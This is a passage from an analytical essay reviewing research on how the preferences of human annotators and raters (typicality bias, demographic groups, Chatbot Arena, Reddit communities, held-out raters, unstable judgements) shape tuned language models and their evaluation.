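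Whatever the cause, the direct effect on a win rate looks small. If another group were indifferent to these words, the gap between the two groups would be 2.4 percentage points on pairs chosen to differ as much as possible. The gap could be larger if the other group disliked the words, or if a human writer used even fewer of them.

### A taste for familiar wording

People also tend to like text that feels familiar, wherever they come from. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call the resulting preference for familiar text in training data *typicality bias*. They link it to psychological findings that people come to like what they encounter often and judge easy-to-read text to be truer and better.

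To measure typicality, they use the probability that a base model gives a response, since it has learned from an enormous amount of ordinary text. Their formula splits the reward into two main parts:

reward = true usefulness + α × log(base model's probability of the response)

If α is above zero, annotators favour the more typical of two equally useful responses. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs with equal correctness ratings, a response one standard deviation more typical than the other had 42% to 47% higher odds of being rated more helpful, depending on the base model. That corresponds to getting the higher rating about 59% of the time instead of 50%. The responses could still differ in clarity or completeness, so some of this preference may reflect real differences in quality.

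Tuning then amplifies the lean. Putting this reward into the usual formula for a fully optimised model gives

tuned probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true usefulness/β)

Suppose α equals β and two jokes are equally good, but the base model tells the first twice as often as the second. The exponent is then 2, so the tuned model tells the first joke four times as often. The larger α is relative to β, the closer the tuned model comes to telling only the first joke. Zhang and colleagues offer this as one reason tuned models repeat themselves. Their estimates of α use the average probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole response, so one can't put the estimates into the formula to predict the size of the effect.

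Typicality bias probably extends well beyond any one pool of annotators. Zhang and colleagues tested five base models on four preference datasets. In every combination, the base model gave the preferred response the higher probability more than half the time, from 52% to 62%. The results were similar, at 58% to 60%, for a dataset that contained GPT-4's choices instead of people's. If most readers share the bias, overlap between annotators and raters does not cause it.

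A reward for what Base finds typical also does not explain "nuanced" very well. Base hardly ever used the word, so such a reward should generally have made it rarer still. A word that is rare overall can still be likely in a particular sentence, so the reward could have favoured "nuanced" in some contexts. But familiarity depends on the reader, and a base model trained mostly on American text is a poor guide to what feels familiar in Lagos. Hern's idea amounts to a bias toward what is typical where the annotators live, which the measure in *Verbalized Sampling* could miss.

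AI judges have a similar preference. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that they prefer text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. It also finds that tuning makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes the model's preferences as a judge. That would suggest that AI judges mostly acquire this preference before any annotator's choices influence them.

### Readers who have seen too much of it

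Juzek and Ward's results hint that annotators and raters who read AI prose all day may come to dislike words known to be typical of it, even if people generally like what they see often. In their 2024 study, 201 participants in India compared abstracts with and without words that AI overuses. When the first sentence contained "delve", participants chose the version without the overused words about 58% of the time. They had no clear preference between the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suspect that their participants, probably young and interested in technology, had learned to associate "delve" with AI. They also concede that forcing ChatGPT to include certain words may have made those abstracts worse.

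Neither experiment compared people who read a lot of AI text with people who read little, so the link with exposure is still a guess. Such a comparison would need to separate the effect of exposure from that of suspicion, because someone can like a word for its familiarity until they start to see it as a sign of AI. If that happens between a model's training and its evaluation, raters may mark the model down for words its annotators rewarded, even if the raters and annotators are the same people.

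## Experiments that change whose preferences a model learns

Developers of commercial models seldom disclose who their annotators were, but researchers who tune their own models can choose the annotators. They can train two copies of a model, each on a different group's preferences, keep everything else the same, and attribute any difference between the copies to the groups.

### Models tuned on different social groups

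*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) came close to that plan. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, and each person judged five replies drawn at random from a set of 1,761. The prompts all concerned gender, and many were hostile. A model without safety filters wrote the replies, and it was sometimes told to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person.

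Participants rated how toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, helpful and stereotyped each reply was on a five-point scale, giving 27,375 ratings. Some groups rated noticeably more harshly than others.

| Groups compared | Quality | Reported gap | If half of the second group's ratings reach a given level, the first group's share is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Toxicity | 18% lower | 45% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Emotional awareness | 27% higher | 56% |
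| Black and White participants | Emotional awareness | 44% higher | 59% |

The reported gaps are changes in odds, so they look larger than the differences in the last column. The paper's abstract gives 27.9% for conservatives, but its results section gives 27% for emotional awareness and 27.9% for sensitivity.

These groups did not differ significantly on helpfulness, the quality closest to what OpenAI's and Anthropic's annotators judged in 2022. The longer version of *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports only one clear gap in helpfulness ratings. People aged 51 to 60 had 41% lower odds of giving a high rating than people aged 18 to 30. People over 60 showed no such difference, but there were only 46 of them. Groups may therefore disagree more about what is offensive or caring than about what is useful.

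People within the same group also often disagreed. Every reply had ratings from at least two participants, and these differed in 85% of cases. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 within the groups, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Ali and colleagues then used direct preference optimization to tune seven models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each group's ratings. Every group contributed the same number of ratings. They used GPT-4o mini to score the tuned models' replies for toxicity and emotional awareness. In separate runs, they changed the rating scale and how they combined conflicting ratings.

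| Change in training | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Five-point scale instead of two-point | Toxicity | −0.044 |
| All ratings instead of a majority vote | Toxicity | −0.084 |
| All ratings instead of unanimous ones only | Toxicity | −0.203 |
| All toxicity ratings instead of no tuning | Toxicity | −0.242 |
| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
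| White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| All emotional-awareness ratings instead of no tuning | Emotional awareness | +0.083 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that technical choices had stronger effects than the choice of group. This is right for toxicity, where replacing men's ratings with women's had about a seventh of the effect of tuning itself. For emotional awareness, though, the gaps between groups were more than half as large as the effect of tuning, and the researchers did not test how the rating scale or the handling of disagreement affected that quality.

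Some of the technical effects may come from differences in the amount of data. Participants disagreed on 85% of the replies, so keeping only unanimous ratings leaves roughly 260 of the 1,761. The two-point scale also discards neutral ratings. But the amount of data can't explain why averaging the ratings for each reply reduced toxicity by 0.229 and picking one at random reduced it by only 0.146, since both methods leave one rating per reply. Averaging probably did better because it removes some of the noise in individual judgements.

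In all three group comparisons, the model that learned from the harsher group scored better. Women saw more toxicity than men, and the model tuned on women's ratings was less toxic. Liberals and White participants saw less emotional awareness in the replies, and the models tuned on their ratings showed more of it. Harsher ratings don't necessarily reflect different preferences. If one group marked every reply a point lower than the other, both would still rank the replies in the same order and pick the same winners in pairwise comparisons. Ordinary preference training uses such comparisons, so it might carry less of the difference between groups into the model.

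The judge, GPT-4o mini, also complicates the result. Two experts checked it on 50 replies and agreed with it 85% of the time. But Alipour and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's judgements of offensive text match White people's better than Black people's. If the same holds for emotional awareness, the model tuned on White participants' ratings may have scored higher because it had learned standards closer to the judge's. That would be a case of overlap, with an AI judge in place of human raters.

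The gaps were consistent across the seven models, but all seven learned from the same participants. Only 138 participants were Black, and they gave 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Agreement among the models does not show that a different 138 Black participants would have produced the same gap.

The experiment makes it likely that the choice of annotators can measurably change a model's behaviour. It did not test whether conservatives would prefer the model tuned on conservatives' ratings, because no participants judged the tuned models.

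### Four countries, one small model

Toxicity and emotional awareness have little to do with most of the stylistic habits that might sway a rater, such as frequent use of lists. In an exploratory experiment posted on an online forum, researchers looked at those habits more directly. They used participants' ratings of chatbot replies in the PRISM dataset to build about 600 pairs of high- and low-scoring replies for each of four countries (the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico). They left out conversations about values and controversial subjects, then tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on each country's pairs.

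The American and British copies wrote 290 answers to 30 neutral prompts, and the researchers measured 22 features of each answer, such as length, punctuation and hedging. Three features differed reliably, though chance alone would produce about one such difference among 22 features. The American copy used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the British copy used more question marks. All three differences were below 0.3 standard deviations.

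A statistical classifier using all 22 features correctly identified which copy had written an answer 52.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for always guessing "American", since the American copy wrote 150 of the 290 answers. The copies' answers to opinion polls did not reliably move towards those of their own annotators' countries either.

This is weak evidence that annotators' nationality doesn't matter. A model with half a billion parameters may not learn a subtle preference from 600 pairs, and Americans and Britons may like much the same prose. The style test did not include the Chilean and Mexican copies. The participants also chose what to talk about, so each copy learned from different conversations as well as different people's scores. Even the small differences in punctuation are therefore hard to attribute to taste.

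Annotators can also choose only among the replies they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) argues that the usual way of collecting preferences cannot teach a model certain preferences. Ali and colleagues cite its finding that 21 leading models showed far less variation in preferences than people in five countries. If every candidate reply uses bullet points, an annotator who prefers paragraphs can't choose one, so the training data won't record that preference. Two groups of annotators with different tastes could then produce nearly identical models.

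### Training on Chatbot Arena data

Training a model on data from the same site that supplied its test had a much larger effect. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter base model, varying only the share of training data from Chatbot Arena. The rest was a mixture of instruction-following, multilingual, mathematical and coding examples. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which made the base model and has entered its own models on Chatbot Arena.

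They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts that Arena users had submitted. For each prompt, they compared a copy's answer head-to-head with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Correct answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
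| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues interpret this as a gain on Arena that does not carry over to other tasks. They call their estimate of the gain conservative because they did not try to find the best mixture or settings.

GPT-4o judged every comparison, so the experiment did not measure Arena users' preferences directly. Singh and colleagues defend the choice by noting that ArenaHard results correlate at 98.6% with the rankings from Arena's human votes. But that correlation covers models that differ widely in quality, so it is weaker evidence that GPT-4o and Arena users would agree when comparing three copies of one model.

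GPT-4o, the judge, may also have given higher scores to answers written like its own. OpenAI's models supply an estimated fifth of the answers on Chatbot Arena. If the training data included those answers, a copy trained on more Arena data would have learned to write more like GPT-4o.

The copies could have improved by learning which questions Arena users ask, as well as which answers they like. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received from the site in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% if near-duplicates are included. If 9% of the ArenaHard prompts had a close match in the training data, and training raised the model's win rate on those from 23.5% to 100%, its overall win rate would rise by about 7 points. The actual gain was 26.4 points. The share of matches could be higher if the training data covered many months, but repeated questions probably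 don't explain the whole gain.

Learning the general kind of question may explain more of the gain. According to Singh and colleagues, Arena's users are disproportionately developers and pose many puzzles and mathematics problems. One released sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Training on such conversations gives a model practice at the kinds of questions ArenaHard tests, whoever judges the answers. Nearly three-quarters of the gain came with the first 30% of Arena data, as one might expect if the model mainly needed to see some examples of the task.

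The experiment also seems to have used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, rather than preference training. Singh and colleagues describe the Arena data simply as samples from the site's contests. The model could have learned users' preferences from their votes only if the votes influenced which answers it imitated. If the data included losing answers as well as winning ones, the model mostly learned how other chatbots reply.

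The flat MMLU scores don't show how much of the gain was in quality. A multiple-choice test doesn't measure tone or layout, so a model that had become better at conversation in ways everyone would appreciate could also have a flat score. Open-ended prompts from another source, scored by a different judge, would have been a more informative check. In the win-rate formula, Arena data raised Δq + w·Δs by about 1.2, and any part of that increase could be quality.

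A follow-up could separate the effect of annotators' preferences from the effect of the prompts by keeping the prompts fixed. Researchers would take one set of Arena prompts, with two answers to each, and tune one copy of a model on Arena users' choices and another on the choices of a different pool, such as Prolific participants. Both copies would be trained on the same prompts, so any difference between them would come from the two pools' choices.

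### Right and wrong communities on Reddit

In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) trained a single model to write for different communities. They collected about 1.4 million pairs of comments from 187 subreddits, the separate forums that make up Reddit. In each pair, one comment had received at least twice as many upvotes as the other despite being posted later. They tuned Llama 2 7B on these pairs with the subreddit's name in front of each question. When given a different subreddit name, the finished model, CoMPO, can answer the same question for r/Conservative or for another political forum.

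GPT-4 rated the answers worse when the researchers replaced the correct subreddit name with a random one from the same subject area. It judged which answer would receive more upvotes in the original subreddit, and answers written for the wrong subreddit won 41% of comparisons on politics, 44% on history and science, 46% on gender and sexuality, and 48% on finance.

Part of this loss may have causes other than taste. Some of the science forums cover a single discipline, and some of the political ones cover a single country or politician, so a wrong forum name could lead to an answer on the wrong topic. GPT-4 was also told which community it was judging for, and may have favored answers that fit its own assumptions about that community.

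Kumar and colleagues also recruited raters through Prolific who resembled the members of eight subreddits, for example women for r/AskWomen who used Reddit. The raters compared CoMPO with a model tuned on the same votes without community names. They chose CoMPO in 46.5% of 717 judgements and the other model in 37.1%, and called the rest ties. CoMPO's lead was largest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%, while the results for history forums were mixed.

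These raters predicted which answer would get more upvotes, rather than saying which they liked better. Only 58% were at least occasional users of the subreddit, and the others browsed it for five to ten minutes first. They could spot an answer for r/Conservative, which suggests that the model had learned something recognisable about that community, but it could be a stereotype that members would find tiresome.

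A preliminary test in *COMPO* gives some idea of how much taste the communities share. Kumar and colleagues trained reward models to predict which of two comments had received more upvotes. Without the subreddit's name, the models were right 63% to 66% of the time. Adding the name improved this by between 0.1 and 1.2 percentage points, depending on the subject, so most of the models' predictive ability did not depend on being told the community. Some questions reveal the community, however, so the models may have inferred it without the name.

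### The crossed design

A direct test of overlap needs two pools of people, each supplying both annotators and raters. Researchers would tune one copy of a model on pool A's choices and another on pool B's, using the same prompts and candidate replies. New raters from both pools would then compare each copy's output with the same human-written texts. The table shows invented results.

| | Raters from pool A | Raters from pool B |
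|---|---|---|
| Model tuned on pool A | 73% | 60% |
| Model tuned on pool B | 65% | 65% |

All four cells are needed to rule out two other explanations for these results. Pool A's raters favour the model tuned on their own pool, at 73% to 65%, but pool B's raters put the two models in the opposite order, so the first model is not better for everyone. That model also does better with pool A's raters than with pool B's. This is not because pool A's raters are more generous to any AI text, since they show no extra generosity to the second model.

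The same reasoning works in the formula from the first section. Let L stand for the log-odds of a win in each cell, with the annotators' pool first and the raters' pool second. If both pools see the same quality, then

(L_AA − L_AB) − (L_BA − L_BB) = (w_A − w_B) × (Δs_A − Δs_B)

where w_A and w_B are the two pools' weights for a stylistic feature, and Δs_A and Δs_B are how much more of it each model uses than the human writers do. Quality cancels out, even if one model is better than the other. In the table, pool A has a weight of 0.6, pool B is indifferent, and only the first model uses the feature more than people do. The left side is (1.0 − 0.4) − (0.6 − 0.6), or 0.6, and so is the right side.

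The right side is a product, so it is zero if the pools have the same taste, or if their tastes differ but the difference doesn't affect the models. In either case, training on a pool gives a model no special advantage with that pool's raters, at least on this feature.

There appears to be no published experiment in which two groups of people each rate both a model tuned on their own group's preferences and one tuned on the other group's. Ali and colleagues tuned models on different groups' preferences but used GPT-4o mini in place of both groups of raters. Kumar and colleagues used only GPT-4 to compare answers meant for the right community with answers meant for the wrong one, and their human raters never saw answers meant for another community.

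Other studies compare groups of raters but could not vary who had annotated for the models. Petrova and colleagues estimated an overall strength for each of 28 existing models, then added an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group of raters. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) draws on 174,000 votes from the same leaderboard and considers how often two groups of raters would prefer opposite models. Petrova and colleagues' method would still suit a crossed experiment well. It estimates the effects of age, ethnicity and politics together, so researchers can tell whether a preference among young Democrats goes with their age or their party. They could add a term for whether a rater belongs to the group that trained the model.

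Such an experiment can be small if the effect is large. The human texts are not strictly necessary, because raters can compare the two tuned models directly. In the example, pool A's raters would choose the model tuned on pool A 60% of the time, and pool B's raters would choose it 45% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level would take about 170 independent votes from each pool. For a gap of 2.4 points, which Juzek and Ward's word experiment would imply if a second pool were indifferent, it would take about 6,800 votes from each.

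## Do the preferences hold for people who supplied no training data?

The crossed experiment needs two tuned models and two pools of people, but a simpler test needs only one tuned model. Researchers ask the model's annotators to compare it with a rival, then ask held-out raters, who supplied none of the training judgements, to make the same kind of comparison. If the annotators prefer the model mainly because it has learned their personal tastes, the held-out raters should choose it less often than they do.

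### OpenAI's held-out contractors

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on InstructGPT in 2022. They hired a second set of contractors from the same vendors, did not screen them, and used none of their judgements in training. These held-out raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original contractors. The result held both for prompts customers had written for InstructGPT and for those they had written for GPT-3.

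The formula from the first section shows roughly how large an effect this test could have missed. The original team's win rate of 85% corresponds to log-odds of 1.73. If 0.6 of that came from a liking for the model's style that only the original team had, held-out raters would have chosen InstructGPT 76% of the time, and the nine-point drop would probably have been visible. If that liking accounted for only 0.1, the win rate among held-out raters would have been 84%, a one-point drop that is within the three-point margin of error. The test is therefore good evidence against a large effect of shared individuals, but it could not have detected a small one.

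GPT-3 was also a weak opponent, and style decides fewer comparisons when one side is much better. A drop of 0.6 in log-odds lowers a model's win rate by nine points if it starts at 85%, but by 13 points if it starts at 73%. Comparing the model with a good human writer would therefore have been a more sensitive test.

The held-out raters came from the same vendors as the original team and probably followed the same guidelines, so tastes common to both groups would still have helped InstructGPT. The main known difference is that the original team had passed a test that partly measured agreement with OpenAI's researchers. The preference for InstructGPT evidently did not depend on selecting raters this way. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and say that broader groups of users need further study.

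They also tested how well the reward model predicted the choices of new people. They divided their contractors into five groups, trained a reward model on the comparisons of four groups, and had it predict the choices of the fifth. They did this five times, leaving out a different group each time, and repeated the training with three random seeds. The reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by those in the group left out.

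Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The reward models beat that by 22.4 percentage points for people in the training data and by 19.6 points for people outside it, so about seven-eighths of their advantage over guessing carried over to new people. Contractors on the team agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the reward models predicted the choices of people in the training data about as well as a colleague's choices would have, and those of new people slightly less well.

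The 2.8-point gap roughly measures how much individual taste the reward models had picked up. It doesn't translate directly into a win rate, because reinforcement learning can amplify a slight bias. But the held-out raters' votes suggest that it didn't amplify it much in InstructGPT.

### Prolific workers and one-time participants

Models can depend much more heavily on particular people when a few people supply most of the data. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets of questions or sentences written by paid workers. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on most of the workers' material and tested it on material from five workers who were not in the training data. They compared its accuracy with the accuracy on a random test set of the same size, and repeated this for five sets of workers.

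| Dataset | Workers | Examples | Change in accuracy with unseen workers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 84 | 5,457 | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 132 | 11,096 | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 380 | 402,517 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

The drop in OpenBookQA could have occurred because the unseen workers wrote harder questions. To check this, Geva and colleagues removed each of the most productive workers' examples from the training data in turn, then put 10% to 30% of them back. Accuracy on the worker's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, but hardly changed in MNLI. In the first two datasets, BERT had apparently learned how particular people wrote. Geva and colleagues recommend that training and test data come from different people.

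A 23-point drop is a poor estimate for preference training, because someone who writes a question leaves more traces of their habits than someone who chooses between two answers. OpenAI's comparable drop was only 2.8 points. Having few contributors may still matter in preference training, though. About 20 workers supplied most of Anthropic's comparisons in 2022, so its reward model could have learned more individual taste than one trained with thousands of annotators.

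In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) used ratings, which are closer to preference data. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict how 2,614 people had rated short texts and conversations for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. One version of the model received only the text. Others also received either the rater's identification number or their age, gender, race and education.

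Demographic details improved the predictions a little, and ID numbers improved them much more, when the same people appeared in training and testing. Neither helped with people who were absent from the training data. The demographic details had mainly improved predictions for people whose combination of traits was unique in the data, so the details had served to identify individuals, as the ID numbers did.

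A model can therefore learn an individual's habits, but in these tasks, knowing the age, gender, race and education of a person who supplied no training data barely helped it predict how that person would rate a text. This weakens the idea that raters favour a model because people of similar age or education trained it. *Beyond Demographics* did not test other traits that annotators and raters could still share, such as long experience of judging AI text for pay.

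Even individual taste can be hard to find in preference data. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model with one part that all users share and another that varies by user. The method recovered individual tastes planted in artificial data, but on two real datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, the individual part did not reliably improve prediction.

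### Predicting the votes of Prolific's participants

Petrova and colleagues' ranking of 28 models came from HUMAINE, an ongoing study by Prolific. By June 2026 the study covered 51 models and had collected 50,769 votes with a clear winner from 23,707 people in the United States and Britain. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reports an attempt to predict those votes from features of the conversations, such as length, structure, hedging and flattery, and from an AI judge's quality scores. The predictions were right about 66% of the time, and they were equally accurate for people who had supplied none of the training votes.

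The average HUMAINE participant cast only about two decisive votes, so the prediction model had little chance to learn anyone's personal habits and predicted just as well when those people were missing. OpenAI had about 33,000 prompts for its reward model and about 40 contractors, or roughly 800 prompts per contractor. HUMAINE's larger size and better result therefore don't make it a stronger test than OpenAI's. Everyone in HUMAINE also came from Prolific, and a taste peculiar to its participants would improve the predictions for new participants as much as for old ones.

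Prolific tried several ways to raise accuracy above 66%. Using an AI judge that read both conversations, and in one version also the participant's own past reasoning, improved accuracy by about one point. Sorting participants into hidden types did not improve it. The other third of the votes may reflect steady preferences that the measurements miss, or choices that people would make differently on another day. Having the same people judge the same comparisons twice could distinguish these explanations, but Prolific had not yet run that experiment.

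### How 1% can fit with a change of several places

Prolific's two publications seem to conflict on how much raters' demographics matter. Petrova and colleagues found that models' ranks shifted by an average of 2.8 places with raters' age, and by less with their politics and ethnicity. *The State of HUMAINE* reports that demographics explain only about 1% of "how people judge".

The 1% applies to individuals, whereas ranks are based on averages over thousands of people. According to Prolific, a slight tilt in each person's choices, repeated across a group, is enough to move a model several places where its neighbours are nearly tied. Suppose, for illustration, that neighbouring models are 0.03 apart in log-odds. If a model scores 0.09 higher in one age group than on average, it rises about three places in that group, but its win rate against an otherwise equal opponent rises only from 50%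 to 52%.

The 1% figure comes from how much participants wrote in their optional comments, which Prolific uses as a sign of engagement. It does not measure which model people choose. Prolific separately compared demographic groups on their style of judging, such as whether a participant found the winner better on every criterion or only on some. The association between demographic group and judging style was about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

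Even if demographics did explain only 1% of the variation in votes, the effect on a win rate could be considerable. For two groups of equal size with win rates p₁ and p₂, the share of the variation in individual votes that group membership explains is

(p₁ − p₂)² / (4p̄(1 − p̄))

where p̄ is the average of the two win rates.

| Win rate in one group | Win rate in the other | Gap, in points | Variation explained |
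|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 50% | 2 | 0.04% |
| 55% | 45% | 10 | 1% |
| 73% | 60% | 13 | 1.9% |
| 73% | 45% | 28 | 8.1% |

Individual votes vary so much that group membership explains little of the variation, even when the groups' averages differ widely. For example, the table's 13-point gap, taken from the first section, between raters who like a model's style and raters who are indifferent to it would explain less than 2% of the variation. A low percentage therefore cannot rule out a sizeable overlap effect. The groups' win rates would be more informative than either the 1% or the change in ranks.

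Petrova and colleagues warn that tuning models on feedback from a narrow, tech-savvy group may produce models that serve other people less well. Yet Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first overall, did better with older people than with younger ones. Its annotators' ages are unknown, but if they were as young as OpenAI's contractors in 2022, tastes shared within an age group can't explain its lead.

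Rankings also differ by country. According to *The State of HUMAINE*, DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship rank three to four places higher in the United States than in Britain, while Claude Opus models and OpenAI's chat models rank three to four places higher in Britain. Prolific attributes the split to Americans favouring substance and Britons favouring style. If so, a study that recruits in only one of the two countries will slightly favour one kind of model, whoever trained it. Americans and Britons might disagree more when comparing a model with a person, because a model's style probably differs more from a person's than from another model's.

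Prolific has a commercial interest in careful recruitment, which bears on both publications. In a review of its 2025 product updates, it presented HUMAINE as evidence that preferences vary significantly by age. The later report's conclusion that demographics reveal little about individuals is somewhat more credible because it partly runs against that interest. But the report proposes measuring participants' psychology instead, and Prolific is already recontacting participants to do so.

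### Preferences that reverse from one dataset to another

OpenAI and Prolific each drew their training and test judgements from much the same pool. Preference datasets from different sources allow a wider comparison. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven such datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers.

For each pair of answers, Movva and colleagues represented both texts as lists of numbers and subtracted one list from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe these differences using 32 features, about four of which applied to any one pair. They used a language model to name each feature from examples, with names such as "uses informal, colloquial language or slang". They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's predicted win rate, holding length constant.

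| Dataset | Whose choices | Some effects on win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Uncertainty or deflection −14; helping with violent or illegal requests −14 |
| PRISM | Participants from Prolific | Neutral, formal tone +9; refusing to give an opinion on controversial topics −14 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in several countries | Direct, on-topic answers +36; paragraphs instead of bullet points −48 |
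| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | Headings, lists and bold type +19; refusing a request −31 |
| Reddit | Forum users | Informal language or slang +7; a joke instead of advice +3 |

Across the datasets, people consistently favored direct, relevant answers, and they preferred structured formatting to plain paragraphs. A model that learned these habits from one pool would probably please the others too, which fits OpenAI's result with held-out raters.

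Other preferences reversed between datasets. In a further comparison, a language model marked which answer showed a given feature more strongly in each of 10,000 pairs per dataset. Flippant jokes raised an answer's chances of being preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered them in HH-RLHF. Arena users strongly favoured an informal tone, whereas the largest effect in PRISM was a dislike of it. Reddit users liked a critical stance that stressed harmful consequences, but Community Alignment's annotators did not.

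HH-RLHF and PRISM recorded the choices of paid participants, while voters on Reddit and Arena are volunteers. The reversals could mean that paid annotators have more sober tastes than the public. In that case, a model tuned on their choices would do better with paid raters than with the public, even if none of those raters had ever annotated for its developer.

But the datasets also differ in what people were reading. On Reddit, people vote on other users' comments in a forum where jokes are welcome, and the same people might dislike a joke from a chatbot they had asked for help. Movva and colleagues give an example of how such results can mislead. Mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate in Community Alignment by 34 points, although three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Examples suggest that the annotators rejected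 these answers because sustainability was irrelevant to the question.

The preferences in PRISM and Community Alignment also differ partly because people had different kinds of answers to choose between. Both gave people the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM took its answers from 21 models, which differed in tone and in whether they would discuss the subject at all. Community Alignment had one model write four answers with diverse values, so the answers varied less in style and more in content.

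Differences in preference can change a ranking substantially, whatever their cause. Movva and colleagues reversed the Arena votes in which users had most clearly chosen an unsafe answer over a refusal, then recalculated the models' scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, enough to turn an even contest into one it would win 66% of the time, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. The researchers reversed the votes as a correction and did not poll a second group of people, but the results give an idea of how much a ranking could change if voters had different views on refusals.

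Annotators within one dataset also disagreed about style. In Community Alignment, the preference for lists over paragraphs varied more between annotators than the preference for any other feature. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Adjusting this one preference for each annotator improved predictions by up to 1.1%, where Eldagla and colleagues' more general method had produced no reliable gain. The improvement is small, but people notice formatting at once, and a rater who prefers paragraphs would probably dislike the heavily formatted answers that the majority had rewarded.

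### Judgements that change when people repeat them

All these tests treat a person's choice as evidence of what they like. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotations do not reflect a stable preference. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind.

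Some annotators had rated nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, 136 of 683 such pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, a dataset of judgements about how harmful a prompt is, 240 of 673 did. One PRISM participant gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. A PluriHarms annotator gave a harm score of 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to another request with much the same meaning.

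In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, the reply and the model were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of these as *non-attitudes*, where the text gave no real basis for a preference, and 14 as *constructed preferences*, where people could reasonably judge the reply in more than one way. For example, someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. All 44 cases were chosen because the scores differed, so these proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

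Ghafouri and colleagues found that PluriHarms annotators who were more consistent than average rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful than the others did. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency makes harm judgements more permissive and does not simply average out.

Alternatively, strict annotators may look consistent because they use only the top of the scale. Someone who gives nearly every prompt a score close to 100 can hardly contradict themselves by 15 points. Removing inconsistent annotators would then mostly remove lenient ones, and the verdicts would change because a stricter group remained. Either way, which annotators a developer keeps affects what the model learns. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer could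 not easily avoid inconsistency by hiring different people.

For taste in prose, the consequences depend on whether the instability is random. Random choices weaken a preference in the training data without removing it. In the earlier example, annotators' 60% preference for bullets made a fully optimised model use them 58 times as often as paragraphs. If a fifth of the annotators' choices are random, their preference for bullets falls to 58%, and the model still uses bullets about 25 times as often as paragraphs.

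Random votes also make differences between pools of raters look smaller. If a fifth of all votes were coin flips, win rates of 73% and 60% would become 68.4% and 58%, and the gap would shrink from 13 points to 10.4. This could account for some of the agreement between OpenAI's original and held-out raters, though noise of that size would not hide a large difference. Random voting could also help explain why Eldagla and colleagues found so little individual taste in PRISM.

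Systematic instability would have the opposite effect. People who judge text quickly may be reacting to surface details such as a confident tone, much as Juzek and Ward suggested for certain words. If so, held-out raters would confirm the preference even if a second reading would change their minds. There are signs that raters react to confidence this way. HH-RLHF's annotators marked down uncertainty, and in HUMAINE an answer whose confidence better matched the evidence had about 9% lower odds of winning. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether unstable judgements change the behaviour of a tuned model. They also accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

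## The same texts shown to experts and to general readers

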